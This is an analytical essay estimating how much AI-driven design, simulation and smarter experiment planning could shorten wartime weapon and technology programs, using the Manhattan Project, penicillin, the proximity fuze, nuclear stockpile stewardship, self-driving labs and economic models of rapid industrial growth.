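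Hindsight makes better ideas look easier to choose than they were. Planners in 1942 could not have known that needle bearings would succeed and that chemists would fail to synthesize penicillin in time, and someone could have proposed either as a shortcut. Better understanding can also add physical work, as when Groves doubled Y-12 after Oppenheimer found that a bomb needed more uranium. Adopting an idea that replaces a half-built plant, like the new barrier at Decatur, wastes work already done. Thermal diffusion avoided that waste, even in 1944, because it fed the existing plants instead of replacing them.

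## How far calculation can replace physical tests

Thinking can shorten testing by making some tests unnecessary. Engineers can predict a result well enough to skip the test, choose more informative tests, or learn more from each test they run.

All three save physical time as well as thinking time. If each test cycle for a fuze takes two weeks of redesign, three weeks of building samples and a day of firing, as in the earlier example, ten cycles take about 51 weeks. Redesigning ten times as fast cuts that to 33 weeks. Needing only five cycles, with redesign at the original speed, cuts it to 26 weeks. Faster redesign and fewer cycles together cut it to 17 weeks.

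### What a prediction needs

To calculate a test result in advance, engineers need to know the laws that govern it, measured values for the quantities in those laws, and earlier tests to check the calculation against. Designers of ordinary steel bridges have all three. The implosion theorists at Los Alamos had few measurements and no earlier bomb to compare with, so they could reject a bad design but could not prove that a good one would work.

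Engineers also need enough computing power. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), a set of slides by a Boeing chief engineer, reports that in 1980 the industry had the equations for airflow but not the hardware to solve them. By 2008 the hardware was much better, but engineers still could not solve every problem that interested them. They usually had to average out the turbulence instead of calculating every eddy.

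### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which it designed around 1980, and 11 for the 787, according to Ball. Over the same period the number of computer runs rose about sixtyfold. A Boeing press release (2003) gives a smaller drop, from more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 to an expected maximum of 12 for the 787. The two sources may count different things, but in both, the number of wings tested falls by a factor of at least four.

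The savings came from comparing candidates on a computer and building models of only the promising ones. This worked because the laws of airflow were known and Boeing could check the calculations against decades of its own wings.

Boeing kept using wind tunnels. Its slides list tunnels in nine places, from Seattle to Gifu in Japan, and describe calculation and testing as complementary for wings with flaps extended. Regulators still certified aircraft by demonstration, and Ball asks when simulation might be enough. He also asks where engineers will get their "gut feel" if they do less testing.

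Testing one-seventh as many wings does not cut an airliner's development time sevenfold. Ball's slides present a shorter development time as a target rather than a result.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States conducted its 1,054th and last nuclear explosive test on 23 September 1992 (Hruby, 2022, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary*). President George H. W. Bush then signed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended.

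Until then, designers had worked in a continual cycle of designing a weapon, exploding it and applying what they learned. A Department of Energy brochure (2017) explains that doing without explosions required a much deeper understanding of how the weapons worked. Scientists divided the operation of a weapon into steps and studied each one with computer models and experiments. They then combined the steps in large simulations and checked these against data from the old explosions.

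Physical experiments continued. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes subcritical plutonium experiments in Nevada, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratories also keep inspecting parts from existing weapons and report on the state of the arsenal every year, according to NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that in August 2024 the head of the agency responsible for U.S. nuclear weapons said there were "no technical reasons" to resume explosive tests. The moratorium on those tests has since become less certain. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the president called for testing to resume.

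Simulation has helped maintain working nuclear weapons for more than three decades, but it could not have replaced the New Mexico test in 1945. Modern simulations draw on data from 47 years of test explosions and have mainly been used to check designs that had already worked. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

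Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for nuclear weapons, is similarly combining a few physical trials with simulation to test a new truck for carrying them. In August 2026 it reported on the truck's second and last full-scale crash test. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how rockets drove the truck, carrying mock weapons, into a barrier. Engineers will use the measurements to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash, though it will be least certain for those that differ most from the real ones.

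### How many successes show reliability

Calculation is less useful for predicting how often a weapon will work, because many failures come from bad welds, cracked wax and other faults that do not appear in the drawings. To measure reliability, testers have to count successes and failures.

If a weapon works with probability R each time, the chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. Testers who want 95 percent confidence need a run of successes so long that a weapon with reliability below R would achieve it less than 5 percent of the time. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, give the minimum number of trials, assuming no failures:

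n = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(R), rounded up

They wrote it for contraband detectors, but it applies to anything that either passes or fails. The table shows how many trials are needed for 95 percent confidence, and how long they would have taken at 50 firings a day, the rate at which the Navy tested its first production fuzes.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Time at 50 a day |
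|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | Under 1 day |
| 99 percent | 299 | 6 days |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | 60 days |
| 99.9999 percent | About 3 million | About 164 years |

The last row corresponds to the fuze team's limit of one burst at the muzzle per million shells. Gilliam and colleagues advise looking for another kind of evidence when the number of trials becomes impossibly large. The fuze team got such evidence by testing the safety switch separately.

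A better design makes the weapon more likely to pass the first time, but it does not reduce the number of trials below 29. A weapon that works 95 percent of the time has a 23 percent chance of 29 straight successes, compared with 75 percent for one that works 99 percent of the time. If a trial fails, testers must either run more trials or send the weapon back for redesign. With one failure allowed, showing 90 percent reliability takes 46 trials instead of 29.

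Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of new tests needed. If a nearly identical version has already succeeded in 19 tests, ten new successes are enough, provided the changes between versions have not affected reliability.

Recording more than pass or fail also helps. NASA requires its inspectors to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they can find 90 percent of cracks of a given size. That takes at least 29 cracked specimens if an inspector records only whether he found each crack. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, explain how ten can be enough if he records the strength of each signal, along with about 40 readings from uncracked metal. The signal level that meets the requirement is

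level = average signal from the cracks − k × standard deviation

With ten specimens k is about 2.4, and with an unlimited number about 1.3, so an inspector with few specimens has to leave a larger margin. The method also assumes that the signals follow a bell curve, and ten specimens are too few to confirm that reliably. Engineers have to justify the assumption from the physics of the instrument and larger sets of earlier data, so part of the saving comes from earlier tests.

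How long testing takes depends on how many trials must happen in sequence, not just on how many there are. With enough guns and fuzes, testers could fire 299 shots in an afternoon. Ten rounds of redesign take much longer, even with only a few shots in each, because every round depends on the results of the one before. Endurance tests are also hard to shorten, because running a hundred centrifuges for one day does not show how one will wear over a hundred days.

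### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory combines machines that run experiments with software that chooses them. The software usually fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks an experiment that looks promising or would resolve a lot of uncertainty. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much this saves. Their main measure is

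acceleration factor = experiments needed by the comparison method ÷ experiments needed by the software

The median factor was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. But most comparisons were with experiments chosen at random, which is not how engineers work. Only 7 of the 33 factors in the review came from new physical experiments, and none of those 7 compared the software with people. The others came from replaying old measurements or running computer models.

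The savings over people look smaller. In one simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten, a factor of about 1.3. That problem had only one variable, and software should have a larger advantage when there are many. In another comparison, 50 chemists and an algorithm each chose experiments to improve a reaction with ten variables, and the results came from existing records. The chemists did better over the first five experiments, but the algorithm was ahead by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. AI with knowledge of chemistry might combine the chemists' good start with the algorithm's better later results.

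The review also includes a case in which software designed structures and a laboratory built and tested them. The task was to find a tough structure made of crossed struts, with four design variables. A plain search tested three copies of each of 600 designs. Software that chose each design from earlier results matched the best of those designs with one-eighteenth as many tests. In a later study, the software started from a standard calculation of how such structures bend and break, and it needed a tenth as many tests as the same software without the calculation. The calculation therefore helped the software choose what to test, but it could not replace testing.

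These structures are far simpler than an engine or a fuze. In other fields, much of the evidence for AI-designed hardware still comes from simulation. *A Comprehensive Review of Large Language Models for Nanophotonics* (2026), which covers tiny optical devices, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran design code. It succeeded in 23 or 76 percent of trials, depending on how the researchers phrased the request. The trials tested only whether the design software worked and included no test of a finished device.

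*La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports on AI that planned real chemical experiments. For a reaction that takes place as chemicals flow through a system, the AI raised the yield from 30 to 59 percent in 23 experiments over five days. The campaign cost less and used much less starting material than one directed by people. The experiments averaged about five hours each, and faster thinking would have shortened only the time spent deciding what to do next.

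Automation can also speed up the physical work. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, collected several measurements:

| Physical work | Usual time | Automated time |
|---|---|---|
| Making 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours |
| Running 688 chemical experiments | About 344 days | 8 days |
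| Heating a material to fuse it | 2 to 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| A protein engineering project | 6 to 12 months | 6 months |

The 688 experiments went so quickly partly because the equipment handled 16 samples at once. The protein project gained less because it had to wait for deliveries, though its researchers thought better planning could cut the project to two months. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that AI could eventually make physical tasks in biomedical research up to 25 times faster and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster. The eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and running of experiments.

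Laboratory results like these provide little evidence about rare failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI in laboratories generally. For example, if 23 experiments all ran without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that AI can run an experiment correctly and then invent an explanation for the result. For example, a measurement can show that a yield rose but not why. If engineers base their next design on the wrong explanation, they may need more tests than if they had no explanation.

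### Better experiments on software

The best recent comparison of AI with human experts, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), involves no physical materials. It measures how well AI plans experiments in AI research, such as choosing training data or training a language model. The AI under test decides what to try and what to conclude. A separate AI writes and runs the code, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

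Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding AI but had to plan their experiments without AI help. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took an expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1.

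This efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. So AI's speed at reaching good results is improving faster than its ability to find results that people could not reach.

The study also has evidence on each of the three ways to save tests. To measure prediction, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

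More thinking seemed to help with choosing experiments. An older model, Opus 5.0, became about 1.4 times as efficient when it had to think at length between experiments, though the difference could be due to chance. It often wrote down its predictions in advance and set conditions for abandoning an experiment.

AI was worse than the best experts at judging what a result meant. The best experts measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same run, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. In a weapon program, rarely repeating runs could lead engineers to build a factory for an improvement that was due to chance.

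None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained an invented component, so the measured advantage comes from combining and adjusting known methods, not from ideas like the ones that would have made the wartime centrifuge work. The experts' submissions contained no invented components either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original.

Software experiments are also unusually convenient because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and reliably shows whether one attempt is better than another. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could also be chance. Wartime engineers often lacked a reliable way to compare designs. Fuze designers had to use reflections from water as a substitute for those from aircraft, and the B-29's designers learned about some faults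 only when the bomber was used in the war.

The figure of 2.3 therefore should not be used for engines, explosives or chemical plants. It shows that AI can already plan some experiments better than strong human experts, which makes similar savings in physical work plausible. Nobody has yet shown that AI has an equally clear advantage over experts across a range of physical engineering problems.

### Effects nobody has measured

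The error in a prediction comes partly from the calculation and partly from the measurements that go into it. If the two are independent, they combine roughly as

total error = √(calculation error² + measurement error²)

Suppose the calculation is off by 5 percent and the measurements by 20 percent. The total error is then 20.6 percent. A perfect calculation would reduce it only to 20 percent, while halving the measurement error would reduce it to about 11 percent. Once the calculation is fairly accurate, further thinking adds little without better data.

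Sometimes engineers know which number they are missing, as the physicists at Los Alamos did before they received reactor-made plutonium. AI could help in such cases by calculating how much each uncertain number affects the design. Engineers could then measure the most important ones first, using small experiments to avoid large mistakes in the design.

Replacing physical tests with calculation is harder when the calculation omits an important effect, as it did with xenon at Hanford. A faster computer would not correct the omission. AI could list effects worth checking, but the list might be long, and engineers would still need measurements to find out which ones mattered.

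Sean Lavelle, a Navy engineer, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that laboratories and test ranges will become the bottleneck once intelligence is abundant, and that the military should expand them before then. More ranges would let engineers run more trials at once, and more laboratories would help them find missing numbers earlier. Engineers would still need to run a new kind of machine under realistic conditions, because some effects appear only under those conditions.

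## How much AI design could cut the novelty penalty

AI that designs weapons could remove most of the months that people in wartime programs spent thinking, and perhaps some of the physical months too. The estimates below are calculated from uncertain judgments, because nobody recorded how many months were spent thinking and only the B-29's novelty penalty was calculated by subtraction.

### How many months were thinking

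For the other three programs, the penalty is roughly the time that someone copying a proven product would have skipped. With a proven design, the bomb's builders would have skipped the 11 months of 1942 spent choosing production methods, the two spent choosing a coolant and perhaps half of the six spent preparing to build at Hanford, so the bomb's penalty is 16 months. A drug company with a good mold and a working tank process would have needed about eight months, five to convert a plant and three to build up output, so penicillin's penalty is the other 22 months. The fuze's penalty is the 17 months of trials before the Navy ordered production.

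| Program | Total months | Penalty | Thinking in the penalty: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 43 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Penicillin | 30 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Proximity fuze | 29 | 17 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| B-29, to the first production aircraft | 35 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| All four | 137 | 71 | 13 | 27 | 41 |

The high figure for the bomb is right if better physicists could have settled most of the choices of 1942 on paper, and the low one if those choices had to wait for experiments such as Fermi's reactor. Penicillin's figures are small because biologists had to grow each mold to find out how good it was. The fuze's middle figure comes from the earlier example of a test cycle, in which redesign takes two of about five weeks. The B-29's range is wide because engineers used the months after the first flight both to correct the engine and to repair the damage it did.

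Thinking thus made up 18, 38 or 58 percent of the combined penalty. Without penicillin, the middle figure would be 49 percent. The four programs are also a small sample, and a favorable one because they all succeeded. The wartime centrifuge and synthetic penicillin never reached useful quantities, and a better idea might have helped them more than it would have helped any program in the table.

### Faster thinking, fewer tests, less building

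The average program in the table took about 34 months. A mature design would have needed 16 of those months anyway, and the other 18 were the novelty penalty. With its share of the penalty rounded to 20, 40 or 60 percent, thinking would account for 3.6, 7.2 or 10.8 months. The calculation tests thinking at ten and a hundred times the original speed under three different physical plans.

The simplest plan leaves all the physical work unchanged. Another halves the number of test cycles, which removes a third of the penalty's physical months if trials took up two-thirds of them. Halving is a guess, between the saving of about a quarter that software achieved over experts in one simulated search and the larger saving that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in AI research. The most optimistic plan also includes a better design, which saves six months of building and production but needs two extra months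 of trials to prove that it works. The decimals are there only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Physical plan | Speed of thinking | Penalty if thinking was 20% of it | 40% | 60% | Total if thinking was 20% of the penalty | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Unchanged | 10 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 30.8 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Unchanged | 100 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 23.3 |
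| Half the test cycles | 10 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 26.0 | 23.9 | 21.9 |
| Half the test cycles | 100 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 20.9 |
| Half the test cycles, less building | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Half the test cycles, less building | 100 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 21.6 | 19.3 | 16.9 |

In the middle estimate, thinking ten times as fast cuts the penalty by 36 percent and the total by 19 percent. Halving the test cycles as well raises those figures to 56 and 30 percent, and the better design raises them to 78 and 41 percent. Going from ten to a hundred times the speed always saves less than a month. So AI's ability to find a plan with fewer trials and less building matters much more than whether it thinks ten or a hundred times as fast as people.

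These savings are probably too large, because they assume that every month of thinking lay on the critical path. But the totals may be too high, because the 16 months that a mature design needs could also include some thinking time. If three of those months were spent drawing plans for the factory, tenfold speed would take another 2.7 months off the total without changing the penalty.

### Why an economic model allows much more

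*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a far larger number. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To allow for the physical side of research, it combines the two kinds of input like this:

research input = (cognitive input)^0.7 × (physical input)^0.3

If the physical input stays the same, ten times the thinking gives about five times the research input, and a hundred times the thinking gives about 25 times, with no upper limit. In the high estimate above, thinking takes up 10.8 of 34 months, or about a third. By contrast, a fixed chain of tasks that is one-third thinking runs 1.4 times as fast when thinking is ten times as fast, and can never run more than 1.5 times as fast.

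The model includes diminishing returns, since researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find. Because of duplication, five times the research input speeds up progress only about 3.4 times. Making progress ten times as fast at first would take about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 21 times if physical inputs did not matter. But even in the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than the 80-fold increase needed.

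The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of US research and development spending that pays for labor, which is about 70 percent. That seems a weak basis for a claim about speed, because the figure includes technicians who build and run experiments, and the Manhattan Project's accounts show that a share of the budget can be a very poor measure of a share of the time.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. In the formula above it is exactly 1. The formula for a single chain of tasks is the same kind of function, with an elasticity of one-half. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, more thinking can help only up to a fixed limit, so a good part of the disagreement is about the value of this elasticity.

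Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace physical input in AI research. They studied how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. With computing power as the physical input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that thinking replaces it easily. When they instead defined the physical input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which means that thinking can hardly replace such experiments.

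Both results come from the same 27 observations, some of which rest on guesswork, so neither is conclusive. The contrast is still useful for thinking about weapons. Better thinking can replace a lot of physical work if engineers can learn what they need from small models and partial tests, but not if every design has to go through a full-scale trial.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which supports the larger number, suggests that AI could ease the physical bottleneck by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments, and by getting more out of old data and simulations. Those savings belong under fewer test cycles in the table, so the two approaches differ partly in what they hold fixed. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear if extra researchers eventually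 have almost nothing to do but wait for experiments.

The two approaches also answer different questions. Progress across the whole economy can come from whichever fields gain most from thinking, and the paper points out that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. An army that needs penicillin depends on progress in medicine. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports an estimate by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only three or four times in chemistry and biology. Even three or four times is well above 1.5, but output can rise without any gain in speed, because a laboratory that runs four projects at once produces four times as much without finishing any of them sooner.

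People could also limit the speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which a person has to make every decision that AI cannot predict from what it already knows. If people do a tenth of the thinking at their usual speed and AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, the thinking as a whole goes only about nine times as fast. Liang assumes this division of labor rather than observing it, and leaves out physical delays, which would add to the total time.

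### The biomedical estimate

Hebenstreit and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to real research. They used 20 measured speed-ups from 16 publications to set two levels of AI speed-up. At the first, AI of the kind already available roughly doubles the speed of both thinking and physical work. The maximum level is the 100-fold gain for thinking and 25-fold gain for physical work mentioned earlier. They applied no speed-up to time that nothing can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow or a tumor to develop.

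Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, three of which are fixed. Speeding up only the cognitive work to the maximum level cuts the project to 12.2 months. Speeding up only the physical work cuts it to 27.4 months, and speeding up both cuts it to 3.6, more than four-fifths of which is the three fixed months.

In the biomedical project, the threefold gain from speeding up thinking alone is much larger than any gain in the wartime estimate with the physical plan unchanged. The main reason is that thinking makes up two-thirds of the biomedical project but only about a fifth of the average wartime program in the middle estimate. Eight senior researchers reported a share similar to the biomedical project's, with thinking making up 73 percent of projects they had led, which took six years on average.

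But the study counts everything except running the experiments as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication. In one of its sources, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spent only about six hours on each review. Most of that time is waiting, which faster thinking does not eliminate unless somebody also changes the procedure. A weapon program does not need journal review, but it has its own approvals.

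All seven researchers who answered the question thought the maximum figure for designing experiments was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about the figure for running them. They found large gains more believable for paperwork, such as preparing manuscripts. All of them rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit. Hebenstreit and colleagues conclude that large gains are possible, but that biology, infrastructure, access to data and human oversight may severely limit them. They call for shared automated laboratories and reform of research and publishing practices.

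Their speed-ups mostly come from single tasks, so it is a big assumption that a whole project could go that fast. On the other hand, they deliberately left out the possibility that simulation could replace experiments, which would remove physical work instead of speeding it up.

### Forecasts in which AI also runs the factory

Several well-known forecasts give larger speed-ups because they let AI direct the workers as well as design the product. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold. They imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones, with AI giving each of them advice in real time and coordinating whole factories. Their figure is the rounded product of three guesses:

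| Source of the gain | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose thinking AI has replaced move to physical work |

Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and their guesses do not apply directly to a wartime program. The war economy had already moved many people into factories, which captured some of the gain from the last factor. Top firms may also owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice through an earpiece would not supply, though Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for this. Tenfold output also does not mean that the first unit arrives ten times sooner. More workers would have helped build the reactors at Hanford, but plutonium would still have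 needed time to accumulate in the fuel.

How well people would work under such direction is also uncertain. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, discuss a society where people with cameras and earpieces carry out AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, though he hopes people would refuse. He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, restarting the factories might take decades. Cotra replies that companies would train AI on such work because it is profitable, or that AI would learn by trial and error. But trial and error takes machine time, as the machinist's spoiled parts did.

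Benjamin Todd and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, both base their estimates on the Second World War. In his post *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd estimates that converted car factories could raise output of humanoid robots from about 10,000 to a billion a year, perhaps in under five years. He guesses that superintelligence could make such an expansion two to ten times as fast as any in history. Kokotajlo replied that a world run by people might match the wartime pace by raising output tenfold each year, which would also reach a billion after five years. He guessed that it would take about one year with superintelligence in charge of everything, and Todd agreed that another fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.

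Todd also pointed out that wartime production had not quite grown tenfold every year, but the gap is large. At the 2.8-fold annual growth that Denain and Rivière found for American fighters, going from 10,000 to a billion would take about 11 years, and at the rate for American tanks, almost eight. If superintelligence made the expansion five times as fast, it would take roughly two years rather than one.

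Kokotajlo gave two main reasons for his fivefold figure. AI could learn from decades of other companies' records instead of from its own mistakes, and SpaceX already seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. The SpaceX comparison is fair evidence against the view that physical limits fix the pace of industry, since both companies face the same physics. But both also employ people who think at human speed, so the difference presumably comes from management, money and a willingness to let rockets fail rather than faster thinking. The comparison also covers only one pair of companies, which he picked because the gap between them is wide.

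In one of Kokotajlo's illustrations, AI takes a week to plan how existing factories could make a million robots a year, and the factories take six months to carry out the plan. Physical work accounts for about 96 percent of that time. A fivefold speed-up of the whole expansion would therefore have to come mostly from faster physical work, so it is little evidence of what faster design would achieve alone.

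### If the whole economy doubled every year

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that industry could grow very fast without any new designs. He assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and robots that it can operate. His estimate uses 2017 government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He finds that if machines did all the labor and most output went into building more machines, the economy could double its physical output about once a year. Growth is slower today mainly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

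With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. But Binder expects today's economy to need several years for its first doubling, because it makes few capable robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from a more technical series on the same model, also allows production methods to change and gets doubling times of four to eight months.

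In an economy like that, the novelty penalty would matter less whenever more of an old product can do the job of a new one. During an 18-month penalty, output of proven goods would grow by a factor of about 2.8. With enough robots to wash and fill the bottles, a country might have made plenty of penicillin by the old surface method, without fermentation tanks. The penalty would still matter for the atomic bomb, because no number of B-24s could have done its job.

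The penalty could matter more between rivals. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. If the fast growth depended on a new product, such as a capable robot, a country that got it 18 months after its rival would be behind in production by a factor of 2.8.

Binder's calculation gives the fastest growth the tables allow, not a prediction. One reader of the post *AI industrial takeoff part 1* objected that advanced chips could hold everything back, even if only after several doublings, because their factories are complex and slow to build. The reply was that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, which addresses the cost of chip factories better than the time needed to build them.

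In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep rising quickly. They think 4 or 5 percent is more reasonable. They are forecasting GDP over a fixed period, while Binder calculates physical output after full automation, whenever that comes, so their estimates conflict less than they appear to.

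### Factories, approvals and faster physical work

How long a factory takes to build depends heavily on where it is. Denain and Rivière put the time for a new robot factory at six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. The 15-month gap between nine months and two years is more than twice the time that tenfold faster thinking saves in the middle estimate, with the plan unchanged. A country that builds slowly might therefore gain more from copying its rival's construction methods than from better designers.

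AI might also speed up construction. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* suggests that robots working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. Davidson and Hadshar are wary of assuming much faster construction. They estimate that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, about 50 times as fast as now, which would cost far more and probably be possible only with much better technology.

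If AI shortened programs, decision delays would take up a larger share of the remaining time. A three-month wait for approval is 9 percent of a 34-month program but 15 percent of a 20-month one. Rules require some waits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a Covid vaccine in the United States, where the regulator's advisers met almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

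If AI also speeds up physical work, by directing people or robots, the effect on the penalty depends on which work it speeds up. In the middle estimate, with thinking ten times as fast and the plan unchanged, the total is 27.5 months and the penalty is 11.5. If AI also halved the 16 months of building and production that a mature design needs too, the total would fall to 19.5 months. The penalty would still be 11.5 months, because a copied weapon would take only eight, and a new weapon would take 2.4 times as long as a copy instead of 1.7 times. To reduce the penalty further, AI would have to shorten the trials, prototyping and other waits that only a new design needs. If it halved those as well, the total would be 14.1 months and the penalty 6.1.

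Trammell and Korinek find a similar difference in their review of economic models. Automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research and development may not do so unless production is automated too.
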